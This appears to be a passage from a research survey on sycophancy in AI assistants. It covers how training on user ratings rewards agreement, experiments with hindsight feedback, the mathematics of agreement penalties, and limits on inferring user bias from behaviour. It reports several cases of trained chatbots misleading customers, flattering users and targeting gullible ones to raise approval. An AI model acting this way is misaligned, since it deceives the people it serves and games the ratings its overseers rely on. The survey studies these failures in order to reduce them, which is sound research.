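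The researchers scored each decision much as in the example, except that the score for a suitable purchase was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $800 when a suitable product was available for $600 scored 0.75. As the model trained on immediate feedback, simulated satisfaction rose steadily while the true score fell below zero. When it trained on hindsight feedback instead, both rose. The researchers found a similar pattern in restaurant recommendations and course advice.

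They then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two trained chatbots. Participants rated the service straight after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
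| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots would have tied in an A/B test based on immediate ratings, even though customers of one regretted their purchases nearly three times as often. Customers who gave higher immediate ratings to the chatbot trained on hindsight also tended to have made better decisions, but the researchers found no significant relationship for the other chatbot. Satisfaction ratings may therefore be a reasonable guide to quality while an assistant is honest, but become useless once training has taught it to mislead.

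The participants were not spending their own money or shopping for something they needed, and they chose their questions from a short menu. The experiment also concerns false claims about products more than agreement with the user. On a public test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685. Training it on immediate feedback raised that score only to 0.700, while training it with hindsight instead lowered the score from 0.685 to 0.667.

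Even so, the principle applies to any advice whose results the user will see. A person who approves of a false restaurant confirmation, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, will change their mind when they find there is no table. A company has good reason to ask users again later about purchases, bookings and code.

### Outcomes that users cannot judge

In the shopping experiment, participants who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. If a chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a suitable television, they would have had no reason to think less of it. This gap matters more in settings other than shopping.

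People often can't tell whether personal advice was good. If an assistant persuades someone not to apologise to a friend, that person never finds out how the friend would have taken an apology. If the friendship suffers, they can blame the friend, as the assistant did.

Advice can also change how people interpret the outcome. A buyer can inspect a television whatever the chatbot said about it, but a person who believes their partner is manipulative may take the partner's next kindness as further proof. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports a laboratory version of this problem, in which people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to supply examples that confirmed their guess. Of the people who instead saw random examples of the true rule, 29.5 per cent discovered it,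 nearly five times the share with the ordinary chatbot.

A participant who left that experiment confident in the wrong rule would have no reason to be less satisfied a month later unless someone told them the right one. Hindsight therefore depends on information from outside the user's own experience and, like the other remedies, requires someone to establish whether the user was right.

Simulation can supply that information, but only as accurately as the simulator models the world. A simulator may be much less reliable about marriages than about whether a television has 8K. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulated outcomes are tolerable because they don't depend on what the assistant told the user, so distorting the reply brings no advantage. That removes one incentive to mislead, but a consistent error can still train the assistant to give bad advice. If the simulator overestimates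 how well people fare after quitting their jobs, training will favour an assistant that encourages quitting, much as happened with risky choices in the simulation by Williams and colleagues.

Waiting for real outcomes brings practical problems. Few users react even to a message they have just read, and fewer would answer a question about last month's advice. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI and invited them back about a year later. Only 439 completed the second survey, and the researchers had to adjust statistically in case these people differed from the rest. A company would also struggle to tell which of a year's conversations had helped or harmed someone, and by then it would probably have replaced the model.

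### Long-term satisfaction and return visits

Using an assistant for longer doesn't necessarily show people the consequences of its advice. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI at all. Those with a model discussed personal matters with it twelve times over three weeks, on topics the researchers chose because the user was doing or considering something possibly unwise. Throughout the study, people with the sycophantic model found it more helpful than those with the neutral model found theirs, and they felt increasingly understood by it.

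Over the same period, they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. The researchers attribute part of the difference to a narrowing gap between how well people felt understood by the AI and by other humans. Participants had no obvious way to trace such a change to the assistant, and they did not rate it lower as a result.

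After withdrawing its April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to "long-term satisfaction", which can mean either that people still like the assistant after weeks of use or that they still approve of its advice once they know the result. The RLHS experiments support approval after the result is known as a target. The three-week study gives a reason to doubt continued liking as a target, because averaging everyone's ratings over time would have favoured the sycophantic model in that study.

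Return visits are the easiest long-term measure to collect, since a company can count them without surveying users. They are useful because people tend to abandon a tool that keeps breaking their code. But in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were more inclined to reuse the model that left them less willing to repair a conflict. Meta's finding that people who give more hearts are more likely to stay doesn't show why they stay.

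Some users may stay because they have come to depend on the assistant. *Living with AI Companions* reports that sustained use of a chatbot for companionship predicted lower well-being, through less interaction with other people. The study was observational, so people whose lives were getting worse for other reasons may have been more likely to keep using the chatbot. In the randomised three-week trial, people who used the sycophantic model became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family, but they did not spend less time with others. Three weeks may be too short for a change in habits to appear.

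A return visit can count for or against an assistant, depending on why the person came back. A company could learn more by separating return visits by kind of use and comparing them with an independent measure of the result. If programmers come back more often and their code passes more tests, the assistant is probably getting better. If people come back more often to talk about the same quarrel, the company would need to read some of the conversations before counting that as a success.

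## How training amplifies agreement, and a penalty that offsets it

Shapira and colleagues work out how far an idealised version of training on user ratings would change a model, which higher ratings for a sycophantic model don't show by themselves. They prove under what condition training makes a model agree more often with false beliefs, and connect that condition to the choices annotators make. They also derive a penalty that would cancel the increase.

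### How training reweights a model's answers

The standard training objective, given earlier, favours high rewards but charges the model for drifting from its starting point. It has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(β · r(x, y)) / Z.

Training multiplies each response's probability under the starting model by e^(βr), then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's responses. In this idealised picture, training makes some existing responses more common and others rarer, without adding new ones, and β sets how strongly it does so.

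Now take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The rate of endorsement changes by

new rate − old rate = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z,

where the covariance is over the starting model's responses. Since Z is positive, the rate rises exactly when endorsing responses tend to have the larger weights.

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and only average rewards matter. The mean reward gap is

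Δ = average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers,

with both averages taken over answers that the starting model would give to that prompt. If Δ is positive, light training makes the model more sycophantic. If Δ is negative, light training makes it less so.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model endorses a false claim 30 per cent of the time, every agreeing answer earns 1 unit more reward than every correcting one, and β is 1. Training multiplies the weight of the agreeing answers by e, about 2.72, so the new rate is

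0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7) ≈ 54 per cent.

The rate would be 76 per cent at a strength of 2 and 90 per cent at 3. The starting rate matters too. A model that endorsed the claim only 2 per cent of the time would reach about 5 per cent at strength 1, because there is little agreement to amplify. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model is largely protected if it is confident of the facts whatever the user believes.

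Real answers don't all earn the same reward, and under strong training the few highest-scoring ones can outweigh the average. Suppose every correction earns 1, while agreeing answers earn 0 nine times in ten and 5 the tenth time, perhaps because those ones are exceptionally flattering. The average favours correction by half a point. At a strength of 0.2, training lowers the rate of agreement slightly, from 30 to 29 per cent, but at a strength of 1 it raises the rate to 71. A developer who checked for sycophancy after a short training run would have been reassured. (Shapira and colleagues give the mirror image of this example, in which a few outstanding corrections reverse a rise.)

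### Mixing two reward signals

A company that trains on a weighted combination of rewards also combines their gaps. As another invented example, let the primary signal have a gap of −0.6, so that it favours correction, and let user feedback have a gap of +1.0. If feedback has a share w of the weight, the combined gap is

−0.6 × (1 − w) + 1.0 × w = −0.6 + 1.6w,

which changes sign when w is 0.375. The table uses the same starting rate of 30 per cent and a strength of 1.

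| Weight on user feedback | Combined gap | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | 19% |
| 20% | −0.28 | 24% |
| 37.5% | 0 | 30% |
| 50% | +0.20 | 34% |

In OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update, a thumbs reward similarly helped weaken a signal that restrained sycophancy. Users could notice a difference before the combined reward starts to favour agreement, because they compare a new release with the previous one, not with the model before preference training. By the same arithmetic, if the previous release had been trained on the primary signal alone, moving 20 per cent of the weight to feedback would raise agreement from 19 to 24 per cent, even though the combined reward would still favour correction.

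With half the weight on a new signal that neither favoured nor penalised agreement, the combined gap would be −0.3 and the rate of agreement 24 per cent. The rate could rise above the original 30 per cent only if the new signal itself favoured agreement.

The sum is this simple only if both signals score the same responses on comparable scales, unlike the rewards in Meta's experiment with hearts.

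### From people's choices to the reward gap

The gap between a reward model's scores for agreeing and correcting answers comes from its training data. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting answer to the same prompt directly affect this gap. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, can't raise one group's scores relative to the other's.

For each such pair, let P be the probability that people choose the agreeing answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this probability implies a reward difference equal to the log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds over all the pairs and call the result the mixed-pair bias. If people's choices fit the model and there is enough data, the bias equals the mean reward gap. The gap of 1 in the first example corresponds to people choosing the agreeing answer 73 per cent of the time.

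It might seem enough to count choices and see whether people prefer agreement in most pairs. That isn't sufficient, because a few heavy defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers are mild, and people choose each of them over a correction 60 per cent of the time. The tenth endorses something so dangerous that people choose it only 1 per cent of the time. Overall, people choose agreement in 54 per cent of comparisons. But the log-odds are +0.41 for the mild answers and −4.6 for the dangerous one, so the average is

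0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6 ≈ −0.09.

The reward therefore favours correction on average, and very light training would reduce agreement.

Even in this exception, agreement would rise from 30 to about 37 per cent with the same numbers and a strength of 1. Training soon makes the dangerous answers so rare that they no longer offset the mild ones, which still score higher than corrections. The resulting model would almost never endorse outrageous claims, but it would endorse ordinary mistakes more often than before.

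People's choices may also not fit the Bradley–Terry formula, for instance if they prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The learned gap can then have the opposite sign from the bias in the data. Shapira and colleagues prove that a large enough bias still produces a gap in the same direction. Suppose the true and predicted probabilities all lie between 10 and 90 per cent, and the predictions are off by 3 percentage points on average. This guarantee then requires a bias above about 0.33, which corresponds to people choosing agreement about 58 per cent of the time in every pair.

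### People who rate answers to their own prompts

Annotators could favour agreement because it seems kinder, even when they don't share the user's belief, or because they hold the same mistaken belief. If shared beliefs explain much of this bias, it should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on these ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings by other people. John Schulman's remark about who does the judging is consistent with this conjecture.

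A hypothetical example shows how much the bias could depend on who rates the answers. Suppose that people who hold a certain misconception choose the agreeing answer 80 per cent of the time, and people who don't hold it choose that answer 30 per cent of the time. If a fifth of annotators hold the misconception, annotators as a group choose the agreeing answer 40 per cent of the time. That gives a bias of −0.41, and a reward model trained on their ratings would learn to correct the user. But everyone who sincerely states the misconception in a prompt holds it, so these users choose the agreeing answer 80 per cent of the time. Their ratings give a bias of +1.39, and a reward model trained on them would learn to agree.

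By this reasoning, who rates the answers matters little when most annotators share the user's misconception. It should matter most for beliefs specific to the user, such as who was to blame for a quarrel, because nobody else starts out on the user's side.

If the conjecture is right, thumbs ratings probably have a larger gap than annotators' choices on the same conversations, so the same weight on them increases sycophancy more. A company could check by having annotators rate a sample of the responses that users rated, then comparing the two sets of ratings on prompts where the user was wrong. Even if users proved more biased, replacing their ratings would lose useful information, since a programmer who has run the code can judge it better than a stranger can.

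Nobody has yet tested the conjecture directly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment that fits it, but the contrast has other possible explanations.

### Best-of-N, and choosing a release

Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N, where a system returns the highest-scoring of N responses. For a response y, let U be the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than y does. The rate of agreement then changes by

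N · Cov(A, U^(N−1)).

Much as in training, agreement rises if agreeing answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones. A large N raises U to a high power, which gives weight only to the very highest scores. In the extreme case where every agreeing answer outscores every correction, a model that agrees 30 per cent of the time would return an agreeing answer 51 per cent of the time with two draws and 76 per cent with four. The formula for picking the best of N draws is exact, whereas real training only approximates the ideal solution.

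By analogy, the formula can describe a company that A/B tests N versions of its assistant and releases the one users like best. Each version replaces a response, its approval rate replaces the reward, and A becomes its rate of sycophancy. Choosing by approval raises sycophancy, on average, if the more sycophantic versions tend to be among the best liked. If approval and sycophancy are unrelated across versions, the choice does not raise sycophancy on average, even if every version is somewhat sycophantic.

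Suppose sycophancy rates across versions have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and a correlation of 0.5 with approval. If sycophancy and approval both follow a bell curve, releasing the best liked of four versions raises sycophancy by about 1 percentage point on average, and releasing the best liked of eight raises it by about 1.4. Both effects are small compared with the change from 30 to 54 per cent in the training example. The analogy is loose, because candidate versions share most of their training and are not independent draws. But a company that had tested its past candidates for sycophancy could estimate the actual correlation by comparing those results with the candidates' approval ratings.

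### How often reward models favour agreement

To see whether such gaps exist in practice, Shapira and colleagues took quiz questions from a public sycophancy test and added a mistaken guess by the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 128 responses, half with an instruction to support the user and half with an instruction to put accuracy first. They then scored the responses with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

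The three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, favoured correction on most prompts. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. That share was similar across the models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user offered a guess.

The researchers next had a different language model answer the same prompts and used best-of-N to pick its answers. As N grew, the model agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. Over the whole set of prompts, the model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

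The best-of-N result supports the theory, though the test was not very demanding. The same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers, so the experiment mainly shows that its preferences carry over from one model's responses to another's. The gaps may partly reflect style, because an instruction to support the user could produce warmer or less hedged writing as well as agreement, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Some prompts don't contain a false belief, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

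### Sycophancy from data that does not favour agreement

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that the theory does not explain. The paper studies the open model OLMo 3, whose developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model.

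An AI judge classified 5.9 per cent of the chosen responses in the training data as agreeing with the user's stance, compared with 6.4 per cent of the rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was chosen only 10.6 per cent of the time. After training, the model abandoned 32 per cent of its correct answers when a user objected, up from 12 per cent, although data like this should have made it less sycophantic.

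The cause seems to be how the developers made the pairs. In about half the data, a large model wrote every chosen response and a small one wrote every rejected response. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to an objection. OLMo 3 apparently learned to resemble the large model in general, including in ways that no single pair showed. When Blank and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in that half and trained on it alone, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent.

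This doesn't contradict the theorems, which treat each prompt separately. Only 11 of about 260,000 training examples had a user correcting the model on a fact, so the behaviour must have carried over from other kinds of prompt. A company therefore can't rule out an increase in sycophancy just by checking its preference data for a bias towards agreement.

The size of the increase depends on the test. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measured the same stage of OLMo 3's training with a different set of objections and found a smaller rise, from 60.5 to 63.8 per cent.

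### Deriving the agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues start from a modest requirement, that after training the model should endorse false claims no more often than it did before. Many models would satisfy this, including the untrained one. Among them, the researchers look for the model closest to what ordinary training would have produced, measuring closeness by the KL divergence. They prove that there is only one such model, and that a company can reach it by running ordinary training with a corrected reward:

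corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y), on prompts where the user's claim is false.

On all other prompts the reward stays as it was. To find λ, let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over its corrections. Ordinary training multiplies the total weight of agreeing answers by m₁ and that of corrections by m₀. The penalty multiplies the weight of agreeing answers by a further e^(−βλ). The two groups keep their original shares if e^(−βλ) · m₁ = m₀, and solving for λ gives

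λ = (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀),

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the first example m₁ / m₀ is e and β is 1, so a penalty of 1 returns the rate of agreement from 54 to 30 per cent.

The penalty is the same for every agreeing answer, so it doesn't change how training ranks those answers against each other. It also doesn't change the ranking among corrections. The penalty is minimal in the sense that training can still teach the model to write clearer or kinder corrections.

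The right penalty, λ, depends on how strong the training is. In the example with a few exceptionally flattering answers, the model needs no penalty at a strength of 0.2 but a penalty of about 1.76 at a strength of 1. A company that trained for longer would have to recalculate λ.

Calculating a separate λ for each prompt would take too much computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average over all prompts with false claims. This is more practical but gives a weaker guarantee, since sycophancy could rise on personal questions while falling on quiz questions.

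### What the penalty depends on

To use the formula, a company must know which claims are false. If it mistakenly applied a penalty of 1 to a true claim, and the reward was otherwise neutral, a model that had agreed with the claim 90 per cent of the time would then agree only 77 per cent.

Reducing sycophancy on questions that have a correct answer may not require a list of false claims. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule developed for surveys in which nobody can check the answers. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what the others will say, and the rule rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. The paper applies the rule to 64 responses by one model to the same question, treating each response as a respondent. Training on this score reduced sycophancy as much as training on the correct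 answers did. The result comes from a single dataset, and the method presumably works only if the model already contains some information about the correct answer. It could bring out information that sycophancy was suppressing, but it could not supply facts the model lacks, such as what happened in somebody's marriage.

A company must also detect agreement, which is hard when a response endorses a claim by leaving out an objection or accepting a question's framing. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will make mistakes, and that training may exploit those mistakes. For example, a model penalised for saying that the user is right could learn to imply it instead.

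Even with a perfect detector, the penalty only prevents an increase over the starting model. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, OLMo 3 scored 83.9 per cent on the ELEPHANT tests of social sycophancy before preference training and 87.9 per cent after it. Preventing that increase would still have left the score at 83.9. A company could choose a larger penalty; in the first example, a penalty of 2 would lower the rate of agreement from 30 to about 14 per cent. But the trained model would then differ more from the one the reward alone would have produced, and might lose some of its other improvements.

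The main open question is how much of the benefit of training a model would lose under this penalty. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with it. They consider sycophancy fairly easy to reduce once a reliable detector exists, and leave to future work whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than cruder methods do.

### Penalties in practice

Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier experiment as evidence that subtracting a penalty works. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a probe, a small classifier applied to a reward model's internal activity, to recognise sycophantic responses. They used about 400 training examples, including some to keep the probe from counting agreement with a correct user as sycophancy. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward.

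To test the penalty, Papadatos and Freedman asked a chat model to comment on 300 poems, telling it that the user either liked or disliked each one. They measured how much the user's opinion affected how positive the comments were. When they used the original reward model, UltraRM, to select among up to 32 responses, the effect of the user's opinion grew with the number of responses. When they added the penalty, the effect shrank as the number of responses grew. A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced the effect even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further. They suggest that one possible reason is that Starling-RM had learned only from AI-generated preferences.

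This evidence is encouraging but limited. The experiment shows that a penalty can make a model's feedback depend less on the user's taste, but liking a poem isn't a false belief, so it doesn't show that the penalty makes the model correct mistakes. The researchers used best-of-N selection and did not train a model on the penalised reward. They also did not measure whether the comments became less useful, and bland comments that ignored the user's opinion would have done well on their test.

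A penalty on individual responses also has little to penalize when hardly any response in the data is openly sycophantic, as with OLMo 3. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried several remedies on the same data in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. Adjusting the reward for individual responses and filtering the data both worked about as well as lowering the learning rate. Both methods reduced sycophancy only to the extent that the model learned less of everything.

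The researchers, at the interpretability company Goodfire, succeeded with a penalty based on the model's internal activity. They first found a direction in that activity that distinguishes sycophantic from non-sycophantic replies. During training, they measured how much the model's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one depended on that direction, and penalised the dependence. Sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO, while the model kept nearly all of the improvement that DPO normally brings on six benchmarks of general ability. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

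Training a model against an internal signal could make what the signal measures harder to detect. Here the original direction became slightly worse at detecting sycophancy, but a newly fitted probe still detected it perfectly.

Fel and colleagues measure the drawbacks of a penalty, which was not done for the agreement penalty, but they study a different kind of penalty. Their method aims only to keep sycophancy at its starting level. Their test counts how often a model changes its answer when a user objects without giving a reason, so a model too stubborn to accept a valid correction would score very well.

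## Whether observed behaviour can reveal a user's bias

Agreement penalties and data filtering both depend on someone judging whether the user was right. A company could skip that judgement if users' behaviour revealed which approvals came from bias. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that, for one simple kind of bias, behaviour doesn't reveal this, however long the company observes it.

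A quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine its value. Suppose you weigh a packed suitcase a thousand times. You will know the total weight very precisely, but not how much of it comes from the suitcase itself, because a heavy suitcase with few clothes can weigh the same as a light one with many. You could find out by weighing the suitcase empty once, but not by weighing it packed more times.

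### A biased user and an unbiased twin

Biechy and colleagues model the user as someone who chooses repeatedly among a few options, such as different sources of advice. Each option succeeds at a fixed rate that the user doesn't know. The user has a range of plausible rates for each option, draws one rate at random from each range, and takes the option with the highest draw. After seeing the result, the user updates the range for that option. This method, Thompson sampling, is a standard way of learning by trial and error.

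The bias distorts the results the user sees. The user registers a true success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. Both numbers stay fixed whatever the user believes. If an option's true success rate is μ, its apparent rate is

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

Take a user who recognises every success but counts half of all failures as successes, so that u is 1 and v is 0.5. Two options that truly succeed 20 and 60 per cent of the time will appear to succeed at rates of

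0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 and 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.

Suppose an unbiased user has the same initial beliefs, but the two options really do succeed 60 and 80 per cent of the time. This user is as likely as the biased user to pick a given option first and, having picked it, as likely to register a success. The same choice and apparent result lead both users to the same beliefs, so the argument repeats for every later choice. Any record of choices and apparent results is therefore equally likely for both users. An observer who begins with even odds that the user is biased will still have even odds after a million choices.

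In simulations, classifiers that saw up to 800 choices per user correctly identified which of the two kinds of user they were seeing about 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. A small language model did no better, and a larger one couldn't either, because the choices contain no information about which kind of user made them.

A thumbs-up is closer to a report of an apparent result than to a choice between options. The proof also covers such reports, because the two users' apparent results follow the same pattern. If both users honestly pressed thumbs-up whenever a result looked like a success, their ratings still wouldn't show which of them was biased.

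The bias in this example does limited damage, because the user still prefers the better option. Sycophancy could be worse, since it may bias the user towards one option. Biechy and colleagues use the same u and v for every option, but their proof also works if the values differ between options. Suppose a frank assistant gives good advice 60 per cent of the time and a flattering one 40 per cent, and the user counts half of the flattering assistant's bad advice as good. The flattering assistant then seems to give good advice 70 per cent of the time. The user comes to prefer it, and behaves exactly as an unbiased user would if that assistant really were better for them.

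### Exposing confirmation bias

People tend to discount evidence that contradicts what they expect. Biechy and colleagues model this confirmation bias with a user who becomes more likely to mistake an option's failure for a success as their confidence in that option grows. They prove that such a user can get stuck on an inferior option permanently. In one simulation, users began with a favourable view of an option that succeeded half the time. About 46 per cent of them got stuck on it, although another option succeeded 80 per cent of the time.

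Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who can interfere with the results can expose a user's confirmation bias. Whether an observer could detect it just by watching is an open question. In their method, the observer picks an option that the user already trusts and makes it fail many times in a row. An unbiased user loses trust in the option and switches to another, while a user with strong confirmation bias sees most of the failures as successes and keeps choosing it. The theorem gives a finite number of failures that is enough to tell the two apart with a chosen accuracy, provided the user is confident enough and the bias is strong enough.

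In the main simulation, when users had to keep choosing the option, 16 forced failures were enough to classify 95 per cent of them correctly, though the theorem guaranteed success only after 260. When users could choose freely, the test took 27 rounds, but unbiased users saw only about 10 failures on average because they soon switched to another option. With a weak enough bias, this free-choice version still hadn't worked after 600 rounds.

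Forced failures may reveal nothing about a fixed bias. If a user sometimes overlooks a success but never mistakes a failure for one, a forced failure looks the same to that user as to the unbiased twin, so the two behave identically. A user who counts half of all failures as successes is easier to detect, because they would see some successes where the twin saw none. Nobody has proved how many rounds that would take. It could take many, since the option would now appear to the biased user to succeed only half the time, and they might abandon it too.

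### Why behaviour needs an interpretation

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) model a person as a set of wants and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. They show that any set of wants is consistent with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Someone who always approves of flattering answers may want flattery and be good at getting it, want the truth but be bad at recognising it, or have no preference and press the approval button out of habit.

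Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't separate a person's goals from their biases. If a person's behaviour fits some goal, it also fits the opposite goal pursued in the opposite way, and the second description is about as short as the first. Another very short description is that people always want to do exactly what they do, which is roughly what a company assumes when it treats approval as a measure of value. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any sensible account of human biases is more complex than these descriptions. That claim is a conjecture with informal support, but the point about opposite goals doesn't depend on it.

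*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains that the same ambiguity is harmless in physics, because if two theories make identical predictions, it doesn't matter which one you use to predict. A company that only wants to forecast thumbs-up ratings can likewise use either explanation. But if it wants to give people what they actually want, it has to choose between the explanations, because a user who wants flattery and a user who wants the truth should get different answers.

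Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. For factual questions, even a modest assumption helps a lot, such as that someone who asks when Napoleon died wants the right date. The company can then treat a thumbs-up for a wrong date as a mistake rather than a preference for wrong dates.

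Another useful assumption is that people's mistakes fade with experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a learner whose average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero. An observer can do nearly as well by copying the learner's latest choice, but the choices may not show how strongly the learner prefers the best option. The assumption that mistakes fade suits a programmer who runs the code an assistant wrote, but not the users in the model by Biechy and colleagues, whose bias never fades.

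### When people know they are choosing badly

People also do things they would rather not do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away.

The model applies this to a feed of posts or videos. The user wants a certain number of items, but an impulse can keep them going after they have had enough. Suppose each wanted item is worth 4 to the user, an unwanted one is worth nothing, and the time spent on each item, wanted or not, would be worth 1 elsewhere.

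| | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 × 3 − 1 = 14 |
| Feed B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 |

In the model, the two feeds have the same distribution of session lengths as well as the same average, so a company that looked only at session length couldn't tell them apart. If it made the items more compulsive without making them better, sessions would get longer until the visit was worth nothing to the user. Making the items any more compulsive than that would make the user quit altogether.

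Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that maximising engagement can give users nearly the best result if no content is very compulsive and all of it is about equally valuable. To find out whether these conditions hold, a company could survey users, check whether fewer people visit while the remaining users stay longer, or insert a break and see who leaves. Each method needs some assumption about how people behave, for instance that a break gives them a chance to act on what they really want.

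Surveys help in this model because users know they have stayed too long. They would help much less with the bias Biechy and colleagues describe, because a user who has mistaken bad advice for good will also rate it as good in a survey. An assistant could cause both problems by prolonging a conversation the user would rather end and by giving the user a false belief that pleases them.

Asking people about their general priorities also has limits. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said mattered to them with how they rated answers from 21 language models. The stated priorities revealed little about which concrete features people rewarded. Specific written comments were more informative; for example, people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. A user's general claim to value honesty may therefore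 be a poor guide to how they will rate a correction.

### What a company can add to its ratings

The theorem about fixed bias applies to an observer who sees users' reactions but has no independent information about the results. In the simulations by Biechy and colleagues, an observer who also saw the true results learned which users were biased. A company can read the conversations and check some of the facts, so the theorem doesn't rule out that it could detect sycophancy.

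Suppose it checks a sample of answers and finds that users approve of all the correct ones and half of the incorrect ones. Those two figures are u and v. If users approve of 70 per cent of the answers to some other set of questions, the company can work backwards:

true success rate = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 40 per cent.

This method works only if users are equally biased on both sets of questions. People who accept half of all answers that give a wrong date may accept far more of the bad advice that takes their side in a quarrel. The company would therefore need to check answers of each kind, which is easy for dates but very hard for advice about quarrels.

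*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) applies a similar idea to recommendations for millions of Twitter users. Its method can estimate value from many signals if the relation between value and one of those signals is already known. For an assistant, that signal might be a user's report that the code passed its tests, or a rating given after the user has seen a clear outcome.

Without such an anchor, more thumbs data makes the estimate of the approval rate more precise but does not resolve the ambiguity. A different kind of behavioural data may help if the company can defend the assumptions that using it requires. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the timing of return visits to separate lasting value from momentary appeal. That could work for a feed that people regret scrolling through. It seems less promising for sycophancy, because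 users who believe that flattering advice helped them have the same reason to return as users who were actually helped by good advice.

Data from many users might also help reveal bias if the users all face the same facts, a possibility that Biechy and colleagues leave for future work. When many people ask about Napoleon's death, they all need the same answer, so differences in their reactions provide information about the people. This is harder when people ask about their own marriages, because each marriage is different and an observer has to guess whether the user or the situation explains the reaction.

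### Testing users with unwelcome answers

Biechy and colleagues don't recommend using their test on real users. Sixteen failures in a row would frustrate people or drive them away, and the researchers say that fabricating outcomes "should be strictly prohibited". For an assistant, a fabricated failure might mean telling someone that working code is broken or that a sound plan is foolish. That would be dishonest, and identifying mistaken users this way would harm the users who were right.

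An unwelcome but true answer is different, since a mistaken user should get one anyway. If a company randomly gives some mistaken users a correction and others an agreeable answer, it wrongs the second group. It could avoid this by correcting everyone and varying only how it explains or supports the correction. To measure how much people like false agreement, it could recruit volunteers, keep to low-stakes questions and tell them the right answers afterwards. Biechy and colleagues likewise call for consent, low stakes and counter-evidence that people can verify. Volunteers who know they are in a study may be more sceptical than usual, so the results could understate the bias.

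The results would also need careful interpretation, because a user who rejects a correction may be biased, but may also be annoyed, tired or right. Biechy and colleagues recommend randomised controls to separate changes of belief from annoyance and distrust, and checks against cases where the truth is known.

Using such tests to estimate how biased ratings are on a given kind of question would be safer than using them to label individual users. If a company stored a bias score in a user's profile and kept training the assistant on approval, it could learn to target users with high scores, as the model that Williams and colleagues trained targeted gullible users.

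## GPT-5: sycophancy scored apart from user approval

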